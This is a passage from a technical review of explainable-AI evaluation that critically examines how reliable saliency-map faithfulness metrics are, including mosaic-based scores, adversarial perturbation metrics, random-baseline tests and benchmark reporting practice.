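The problem is smaller for someone who can deploy the modified network and accept its lower accuracy. Anyone else needs to know how much the network has changed, which Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) tried to measure in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*. Their metric resembles F on a coarser scale. It divides an image into 16 patches, deletes one at a time, and correlates the drops in the output with the relevance of the patches. Before using it, they fine-tuned each network on images, half of which had one random patch missing.

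Fine-tuning raised a ResNet-50's accuracy slightly on intact images, from 76.1% to 76.9%, and much more when the most damaging patch was missing, from 42% to 54%. It changed the probability the network gave to the correct class by 0.049 on average, compared with a difference of 0.133 between two standard networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-16. Grad-CAM maps from before and after fine-tuning also differed much less than maps from those two networks.

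These results make it plausible that light fine-tuning preserves most of what a network does. They are weaker evidence that Gomez and Mouchère's heavier changes, which included training on adversarial images, do the same. The comparison of Grad-CAM maps is also slightly circular, because it uses one of the methods under evaluation to decide whether the evaluation is fair. *F-Fidelity* (2024) relies on a similar comparison, done by eye.

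Another reason Hesse and colleagues chose their missing patches at random is that a mask whose shape depends on the image can reveal the class, as a bird-shaped hole reveals a bird. Gomez and Mouchère's masks depend on the image, so their networks could have learned to use the mask shapes to predict the class. This might make the output more consistent without making the metric better at detecting faithful maps, but nobody has tested whether it happened.

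Retraining can distort the result in a related way when the map contains negative relevance. Cai and colleagues show that ROAR removes the pixels with the highest relevance and leaves those with strongly negative relevance, which often carry information about the class too. A retrained network learns to use these pixels and stays accurate, which makes a good map look bad. Cai and colleagues suggest keeping the most relevant pixels instead and retraining only the final layer, so that the rest of the original network stays unchanged.

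### Scoring maps on mosaics

Fresz and colleagues changed the metric rather than the network. They built on Focus, an existing metric that uses mosaics instead of perturbation. A mosaic is a 2 × 2 grid of photographs, two from a target class and two from other classes. If the network can tell the classes apart, a faithful map should put positive relevance, which marks evidence for the target class, in the two target photographs and negative relevance, which marks evidence against it, in the other two.

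The relevance in a mosaic then falls into four sums:

| | Target photographs | Other photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Positive relevance | True positive ($tp$) | False positive ($fp$) |
| Size of negative relevance | False negative ($fn$) | True negative ($tn$) |

From these sums, Fresz and colleagues calculate the usual measures of a classifier's performance:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{tp}{tp+fp},\qquad \text{sensitivity}=\frac{tp}{tp+fn},\qquad \text{specificity}=\frac{tn}{tn+fp}$$

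Precision, the original Focus score, is the share of positive relevance that lies on the target photographs. Sensitivity is the share of relevance on the target photographs that is positive, and specificity is the share of relevance on the other photographs that is negative. Accuracy is the share of all relevance that is correctly placed, and the F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity.

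They made three sets of mosaics. The first combined tabby cats with sports cars, which networks distinguish easily, and the second combined two similar dog breeds, the Bernese mountain dog and the Greater Swiss mountain dog. These two sets had 200 mosaics each. The third had 10,000 and covered all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They used two networks, ResNet-50 and the smaller VGG11.

The table includes only the four of the eight methods that assign negative relevance: relevance propagation, SHAP, integrated gradients and B-cos. Integrated gradients adds up gradients on the way from a blank image to the real one, and B-cos is a modified network that produces its own maps.

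| Alpha | Cats and cars, ResNet-50 | Cats and cars, VGG11 | Dogs, ResNet-50 | Dogs, VGG11 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Sensitivity | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Specificity | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| F1 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.57 |

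With all eight methods, alpha for precision on ResNet-50 was 0.88 for cats and cars, 0.25 for dogs and 0.71 for ImageNet. Most of these values are much higher than those for perturbation metrics. Fresz and colleagues conclude that the metrics are reliable enough in most cases for choosing between saliency methods. They also say the added metrics have the benefit of generally being more reliable than precision.

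Part of the agreement may come from comparing different networks. B-cos maps explain a B-cos network, while the others explain an ordinary one, and Fresz and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison less direct. A method whose results differ clearly from the others' on nearly every mosaic can raise alpha by itself, as the edge detection baseline did in 2020.

### Two breeds of dog

On the dog mosaics with ResNet-50, alpha is 0.98 for sensitivity and 0.24 for precision. The maps are the same, so the difference must come from the formulas.

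Sensitivity uses only the target photographs. It can be high simply because a method rarely assigns negative relevance to anything. Suppose that a network cannot tell the breeds apart and that a method's map covers all four photographs evenly, with a fixed share $q$ of the relevance positive. Sensitivity is then $q$ and specificity is $1-q$, whatever the mosaic shows. Precision and accuracy are both 0.50, and F1 is $2q/(2q+1)$. Three such methods would score as follows:

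| Positive share of relevance | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 70% | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

None of these maps contains any information about where the target class is. But every mosaic ranks them in the same order by sensitivity, and in exactly the reverse order by specificity, so alpha is 1 for both metrics. With a little noise added, the order by precision or accuracy would be random, and alpha would be near zero. The alpha for F1 would fall in between, because F1 scores follow the same order as sensitivity but are closer together, so noise can change their order more easily.

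The dog results match this pattern. On both networks, alpha is highest for sensitivity and specificity, intermediate for F1, and lowest for precision and accuracy.

The known behavior of the methods is also consistent with this. B-cos assigns hardly any negative relevance, and Fresz and colleagues report that it scores well on sensitivity but has a specificity close to zero. Integrated gradients balances positive and negative relevance, and most of its scores are close to 0.5. Fresz and colleagues note that the imbalance towards positive relevance is strongest when the classes are hard to distinguish.

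Another of the paper's metrics, the false positive rate, provides a direct check. It is the share of relevance on the *wrong* photographs that is positive, so it is sensitivity calculated on the wrong half of the mosaic. Its alpha on the dogs is 0.96, the same as for specificity, because it equals 1 minus specificity. The methods therefore differ in their share of positive relevance almost as consistently on the wrong breed as on the right one. A complete test would also compare the order of all four methods on the two halves, which the paper does not report.

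The near-perfect alpha for sensitivity thus mostly reflects a fixed tendency of each method. Precision has a low alpha on the same mosaics because a location metric has little to measure when a network cannot distinguish the breeds. In that case, a faithful map should spread its relevance over both breeds, so a score near 0.5 is not evidence that a map is unfaithful.

A method's tendency to assign a fixed share of positive relevance explains less of the reliability on the other mosaics. For cats and cars on ResNet-50, even precision, which that share cannot affect, has an alpha of 0.81. Those mosaics therefore give consistent results about which methods put positive relevance on the right photographs.

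### Methods that fail together

Fresz and colleagues also correlated different methods' precision scores across mosaics. For cats and cars on ResNet-50, the highest correlation was 0.54, and most were close to zero. For the dogs, some pairs of methods correlated strongly, and the correlation between Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++ was near 1. Fresz and colleagues summarise this as "The saliency methods tend to work individually but some of them fail jointly."

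The methods may fail together when the network cannot distinguish the breeds but reacts strongly to one photograph, perhaps because the dog in it is larger. Several methods will then put most of their relevance on that photograph, whichever breed is the target. They all score well if it shows the target breed and badly if it does not, so the correlation would reflect which breed was the target rather than how hard the mosaic is to explain. Scoring each mosaic once with each breed as the target would reveal this, because the high and low scores would swap.

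### Wrong maps that always win

A wrong map can also score well on precision. Fresz and colleagues point out that a method that assigns relevance to only one pixel could get perfect scores without providing useful information. If that pixel has positive relevance and lies in a target photograph, $fp$ and $fn$ are both zero, so precision and sensitivity are both 1.

Such a method would also raise the metric's apparent reliability. If it ranked first on every dog mosaic, alpha for precision on ResNet-50 would rise from 0.24 with four methods to about 0.62 with five. Alpha would rise by the same amount if the method always ranked last, and it cannot show whether either rank is correct.

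Average drop can give a nearly perfect score to an uninformative map. A map that gives full relevance to every pixel except one leaves the image almost intact, so the model's confidence hardly falls. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes a plainly incorrect map called Fake-CAM, which outscores leading saliency methods on existing metrics. Some papers, including *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), have stopped using average drop because of a known flaw.

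Average drop had an alpha of 0.61 on the car photographs with ordinary training, close to the usual cut-offs, even though a nearly uniform map can easily score well on it. Average drop in deletion is less vulnerable to such maps but had an alpha of 0.07. Choosing between the two by reliability alone would therefore favour average drop, despite this weakness.

### Perturbations too small to see

Deliberately bad maps can be used to test a metric, because a valid metric should rank them last. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper, 2024) made this the main test of a new metric, which was meant to avoid using images unlike the network's training data without retraining the network.

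Their metric starts from an adversarial version of the image, made by raising or lowering every pixel value by 1 on the 0 to 255 scale. The change is invisible, but its direction at each pixel is chosen to lower the probability of the class. The metric then restores the original pixels in order of relevance and, like insertion, measures the area under the probability curve.

The study compared the metric with deletion and with insertion from a black or a blurred image, using 14 saliency methods and two dummy maps, one made of random numbers and the other produced by an edge detector. The study ranked all 16 on three datasets (ImageNet, photographs of pets and chest X-rays) with five networks each. The random map should come last and the edge map second to last in all 15 combinations.

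| Metric | Edge map second to last | Random map last | Average Kendall's tau, as published | Without self-comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 3 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 0.236 | 0.18 |
| Insertion, black start | 4 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 0.353 | 0.31 |
| Insertion, blurred start | 12 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 0.432 | 0.39 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 0.466 | 0.43 |

Only the new metric passed every time. On average, the random map even did slightly better than Grad-CAM on deletion. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) likewise found that existing perturbation metrics are often poor at separating valid methods from random maps.

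Kendall's tau measures how closely the 15 rankings agree. It resembles alpha with datasets and networks, rather than images, as the raters, so it does not measure how consistent the metric is from one image to the next. The published averages include each ranking's perfect correlation with itself. Removing these 15 values lowers all four averages (last column) but does not change their order.

The dummies inflate tau too. They are in 29 of the 120 pairs in each ranking, and the new metric puts all 29 in the same order every time. Among the 14 real methods alone, the new metric's average tau is only about 0.25, so two rankings agree on about 62% of pairs. Blurred insertion misplaced at least one dummy in three or more combinations, which alone could explain its lower tau. The dummy check is therefore good evidence for the new metric, but the higher tau adds little further evidence.

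Nieradzik and colleagues also report that the probability rose or stayed level in 97% of steps under their metric, compared with about 65% to 67% under the others. They take this as a sign that the images remain similar to those the network was trained on. But undoing a small harmful change should usually raise the probability, whichever pixel comes next, so a curve that rarely falls is little evidence that the metric can identify a faithful map.

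A more serious concern is that the metric, by construction, favours maps based on the plain gradient. For a very small change, the harm done by altering pixel $i$ by one step is roughly proportional to the size of the gradient at that pixel, $|\partial L/\partial x_i|$, where $L$ is the network's loss. The best order for restoring the pixels is therefore roughly the order of gradient size. Plain-gradient maps had the same advantage in the two-pixel linear model when the test darkened each pixel by one unit.

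As this would predict, SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, came first on all three datasets, and the plain gradient came second. Nieradzik and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad is the best available method. Another reading is that their metric measures sensitivity to tiny changes rather than which parts of the image serve as evidence, since a car's wheels are still fully visible after every pixel has changed by one step.

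Hesse and colleagues, whose metric removes whole patches, found the opposite effect when they added SmoothGrad's averaging to other methods, as those methods' maps became less faithful in every case they examined. Their overall ranking is stable, with rank correlations of at least 0.96 when they changed the substitute for the removed patches and at least 0.996 when they retrained from a different random start.

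## Choosing a metric in the light of reliability

A metric can be reliable enough for one purpose but not for another, so the choice should start with what the user wants to know.

| Question | What to compute | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Which saliency method is best on average? | Alpha, the number of images, and the share of images on which each leading method wins | A bias that affects every image |
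| Can this one map be trusted? | How often the map beats random maps of the same image | A low bar, and the choice of substitute |
| Which images are hard to explain? | Correlations between methods, after allowing for confidence and fragility | Images whose output falls easily whatever the map |
| Can one metric replace another? | The correlation between them, compared with the highest value their reliabilities allow | Fragility, and scores that run in opposite directions |

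The second question has no matching coefficient in the 2020 study, since even alpha says little about a single map.

### The 2020 recommendations

Tomsett and colleagues end their paper with advice for people who develop metrics:

- Compare a new metric directly with older ones that are meant to measure the same thing, and state the differences, preferably in numbers.
- If the metric could be implemented in several ways, such as with mean or random replacement, test the versions under different conditions.
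- Look for ways to trick it.
- Encourage users to find out why the scores vary, and how this affects their choice of saliency method.

They advise developers of saliency methods to use several metrics on various datasets and models, and they advise everyone to repeat the reliability checks on their own model and data.

The advice is sound, but a user who finds an alpha of 0.37 cannot learn from it whether to score more images, look for another metric or give up. Using several metrics also allows selective reporting. If four methods were equally good and five metrics ranked them independently, any given method would come first on at least one metric 76% of the time. Developers who use several metrics should therefore choose them before seeing the results, and publish the results for all of them.

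### A procedure for selecting metrics

Gevaert and colleagues turn their findings into a procedure with four steps:

1. Choose a baseline, such as a map of random numbers or an edge detector.
2. Choose the metrics. If the application does not settle the choice, run many metrics and substitutes on a few images, and keep those with a high alpha and low correlations with one another.
3. Use Wilcoxon signed-rank tests to find the methods that beat the baseline.
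4. Compare the best few methods in pairs, with new Wilcoxon tests and the share of images on which each one wins, and take computing cost into account.

They demonstrated it on ImageNet with a random baseline and a pilot study of 64 images. They discarded every metric with an alpha below 0.3, then kept the version of each remaining metric that had the highest alpha. Deletion still correlated strongly with IROF, a version of deletion that removes whole segments. Of the two, they kept IROF because the images were large.

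DeepSHAP and Grad-CAM then did well against the baseline, as did KernelSHAP and LIME, which need far more computation. In the final comparison, Grad-CAM beat DeepSHAP under most of the selected metrics but did much worse under two. The authors suggest that the two maps may contain complementary information, and that a developer might still use only Grad-CAM because it needs much less computation.

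A pilot of 64 images is large enough for this purpose if there are many methods. The standard error of an alpha of 0.3 is roughly 0.03 with 14 methods whose errors are unrelated, and about 0.07 with four. Since several of the 14 methods in the demonstration are closely related, its standard error is probably somewhat above 0.03. Metrics close to the cut-off could therefore land on either side by chance. Running the later tests on new images is also safer, because a metric may have passed the filter partly through chance agreement among those 64.

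### Does a high alpha identify a good metric?

Gevaert and colleagues prefer a high alpha because it allows conclusions about a whole dataset from few images. By the Spearman–Brown formula, average ranks reach a reliability of 0.95 with 45 images if alpha is 0.30 and with 171 if it is 0.10. Their main experiments used 256 images per dataset, enough to reach 0.95 with an alpha of only 0.07. The filter therefore saves computing time, but a metric that fails it could still have produced a stable overall ranking.

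The filter may favor less valid metrics. It would keep a metric with an alpha of 0.80 that rewards edge-like maps and discard one with an alpha of 0.20 that measures faithfulness noisily, even though averaging the second over 256 images would give a ranking with a reliability of 0.98. The dog mosaics show that a consistent bias can produce a high alpha in real metrics too.

Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, also warn that consistency does not guarantee an unbiased metric, because masking by interpolation can give consistent rankings when it leaves useful information in place. Using classifiers of images, sounds and EEG recordings, they compared three ways of masking part of an input: setting it to zero, interpolating from neighbouring values, and their own method, AIM, which copies values from an adversarial version of the input. For each kind of masking, they ranked the saliency methods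 under MoRF and under LeRF, then correlated the two rankings. AIM had the highest correlation in 30 of 48 configurations.

Their second check uses random maps, for which accuracy under MoRF and LeRF should be the same. The gap was generally closest to zero with AIM, and they conclude that AIM introduces less bias. But the top and bottom tenths of a random map are both random samples of the input, so the expected gap is zero however biased the masking is. Any remaining gap is due to chance, which the metric magnifies when it divides by a small total loss of accuracy, so the check measures noise more than bias.

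Which saliency method ranked first also depended on the choice of masking. In all six domains that Hsieh and colleagues summarise, the top method under AIM differed from the top method under either of the other two kinds of masking. For images, SmoothGrad-CAM++ ranked first under AIM, while Grad-CAM ranked first under both alternatives. Neither of their checks can show which result is right.

Deliberately bad maps make a better test, and the procedure already includes a baseline that could provide them, an edge detector. Gevaert and colleagues use it only to test saliency methods. Before computing alpha, a user could also set aside any metric under which the edge detector outranks most of the real methods, as it did under LeRF in 2020. Such a result would be ambiguous, since the real methods might all be poor.

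### New information or noise?

The procedure also favours metrics that correlate weakly with one another, on the assumption that each then adds something new. Tomsett and colleagues treat weak correlation as a warning, because metrics that are all supposed to measure faithfulness ought to agree. Weak correlation could also be due to noise. A metric that returned random numbers would not correlate with any of the others, so the procedure would favour including it.

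The alpha filter would reject that metric. But a metric that always scores SHAP far above sensitivity analysis and otherwise varies at random would pass both filters, even though its differences between images contain no information.

Correlations between metrics across images are also unsuitable for someone choosing a method, because they cannot show whether the metrics rank the methods differently. A user who dropped MoRF or LeRF as redundant in 2020, because the two correlated strongly on SHAP's maps, would have missed that they rank different methods first.

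Sorting the metrics by what they test before looking at correlations can reconcile the two positions. Two metrics that both test whether removing the top-ranked pixels changes the output should correlate about as strongly as their reliabilities allow, in which case one of them is enough. If they do not, something is wrong with at least one. A metric that tests whether the top-ranked pixels are sufficient by themselves measures a different property, and only users interested in that property need it.

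This would also help resolve the ImageNet example. Grad-CAM won under more metrics, but that count depends on which metrics passed the filters. One of the two that favoured DeepSHAP was Minimal Subset Deletion, which counts how many top-ranked pixels must be removed before the predicted class changes. Someone who wants to know which pixels the prediction depends on has good reason to give that result more weight than a simple count would.

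### Testing one map against random ones

A more direct approach for a single map is to test whether it beats chance on its own image. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) introduces such a test for language models, where an explanation assigns relevance to tokens (words or parts of words) instead of pixels. The test keeps the 20% of tokens with the highest relevance, deletes or replaces the rest, and measures how much of the original prediction survives. It then repeats this with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The explanation's win rate is the share of random sets that it beats.

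In their example, a model classifies "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive, and the explanation picks out "gorgeous" and "seductive". If those two words beat 46 of the 50 random sets, the win rate is 92%. The test's p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of random sets that do at least as well}}{50+1}$$

which here is 5/51, or about 0.10. A win rate that sounds excellent is therefore still weak evidence about a single text. To reach the usual 5% level, the explanation would have to beat at least 49 of the 50 sets.

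Basu and Chakraborty applied the test to seven models, four English datasets and two explanation methods, with 500 texts per dataset. When they deleted the other tokens, the explanations were worse than random choices in 18 of the 56 combinations, with an average win rate below 50%. Most were only slightly worse, with 16 of the 18 between 40% and 50%.

Without a comparison to random sets, such explanations can look good. In a separate comparison on models' step-by-step reasoning, the random-set test disagreed with a widely used raw score, which measures how far the output falls when the important part is removed, in 53 of 120 cases. In 49 of those, only the raw score was favourable. One explanation had a raw score of 0.95 but beat only 19% of random choices, because removing almost anything damaged the output.

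The choice of substitute matters here too. In the film review example, replacing the other words with words from other texts, instead of deleting them, lowers the win rate from 92% to 68%. Of 28 combinations of model and dataset, five crossed the authors' 55% threshold for positive evidence when the substitute changed. The largest change was from 86.4% to 42.6%. The authors recommend reporting both results and treating the gap as a measure of uncertainty.

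The same test would be easy to run on images. Tomsett and colleagues scored 100 random pixel orders on every image, so they could have calculated each map's win rate against those orders from data they already had. Because each comparison is within one image, differences in confidence and fragility between images would not affect the win rate.

Random pixels can be an unfair control, however. Grad-CAM marks compact regions, and removing a compact region can hide a whole object part, such as a wheel, whereas removing the same number of scattered pixels leaves the wheel visible. A Grad-CAM map could therefore beat random pixels because of its shape rather than its location. Better controls would be the same map shifted or mirrored, or the same method's map of another image. Even with these controls, beating chance is a modest result that an edge map might also achieve.

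### What researchers report in 2026

Two proposals from 2026 would make researchers document their evaluations more fully. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) proposes a one-page card for every new explanation metric. Its four parts cover what the metric measures, where it applies, how its developers validated it, and how it relates to other metrics. The card includes several of the 2020 recommendations. Developers have to report correlations with related metrics, describe how a method could score well without being better, list known failures, and say which property takes priority when metrics conflict.

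The card includes "stability analysis" but has no specific field for agreement between images, and the completed example, for the deletion metric, gives no reliability coefficient. The card also has no field for whether higher or lower scores are better. In the example, a method that exploits the metric gets a *high* score by making the model's confidence collapse, but under the usual definition a collapse produces a small area under the curve, which counts as a good score. This field would be worth adding because uncertainty about signs made the published correlations between MoRF and LeRF hard to interpret.

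Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, offer a ten-item checklist for studies that use saliency methods and similar explanations. Its items include the reference values, the number of samples, random seeds and estimates of variance. They cite the 2020 study and conclude that researchers should use several different metrics and report the disagreements. Yet the checklist requires only one metric of faithfulness and one of stability (how much the saliency map changes when the image changes slightly). One of their two model answers reports an insertion score of 0.74 with no measure of spread and no score for a random map, so a reader cannot tell whether 0.74 is good.

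Both are proposals, and a recent benchmark shows how far practice is from the 2020 advice. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, by Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues for a 2026 workshop at the computer vision conference CVPR, compares 11 saliency methods on three networks, using ImageNet and ten medical datasets. It ranks the methods on each of six metrics and averages each method's ranks. "Reliability" in the title refers to the saliency methods, and the results don't include alpha, significance tests or the share of images each method won.

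They do publish the spread of scores across images, which the studies criticised in 2020 had left out. But the spread doesn't show how often one method beats another on the same image. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had an average insertion score of 0.630 and SmoothGrad 0.564, with spreads of 0.19 and 0.23. Assuming roughly normal scores, these figures are consistent with Grad-CAM scoring higher on 59% of images if the two methods' scores are uncorrelated across images, or on 74% if they correlate at 0.9.

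The checks described above would also have exposed a problem with the six metrics, and a table of correlations between them would have been enough to show it. Two of the metrics, PIC and AIC, restore the most relevant regions of a blurred image. PIC is meant to measure the network's confidence and AIC whether its answer is correct, but each method's published PIC and AIC values are identical on ImageNet and, with the ResNet-50, on all ten medical datasets. The average rank therefore counts one set of results twice. For blood cell images, the duplicated values range only from 0.497 to 0.501 across the 11 methods, yet they make up a third of each method's average rank.

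The benchmark also lacks a map of random numbers. Kowsar and colleagues use a version of integrated gradients that follows random directions as a "stochastic lower bound", but it still relies on the network's gradients. This method ranked third of 11 on tissue slides with the ResNet-50. Either its maps are too good to serve as a lower bound, or the combined ranking fails to place poor maps near the bottom. A truly random map would have helped to decide between these explanations.

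### What a benchmark should report

The most useful thing to publish is the full table of scores, with one entry for each image, method and metric, because readers can calculate nearly everything else from it. A paper should also state:

- the network, the images, the substitute, the number of pixels replaced, and whether a high or a low score is good on each metric
- alpha for each metric, calculated without baselines, with the methods and the number of images named
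- the share of images on which each leading method beats the next, with a confidence interval
- the scores of a random map and an edge map on the same images
- the correlations between metrics, both across images and between their rankings of the methods
- how much the results change with a second substitute and, if anything in the metric is random, with a second run
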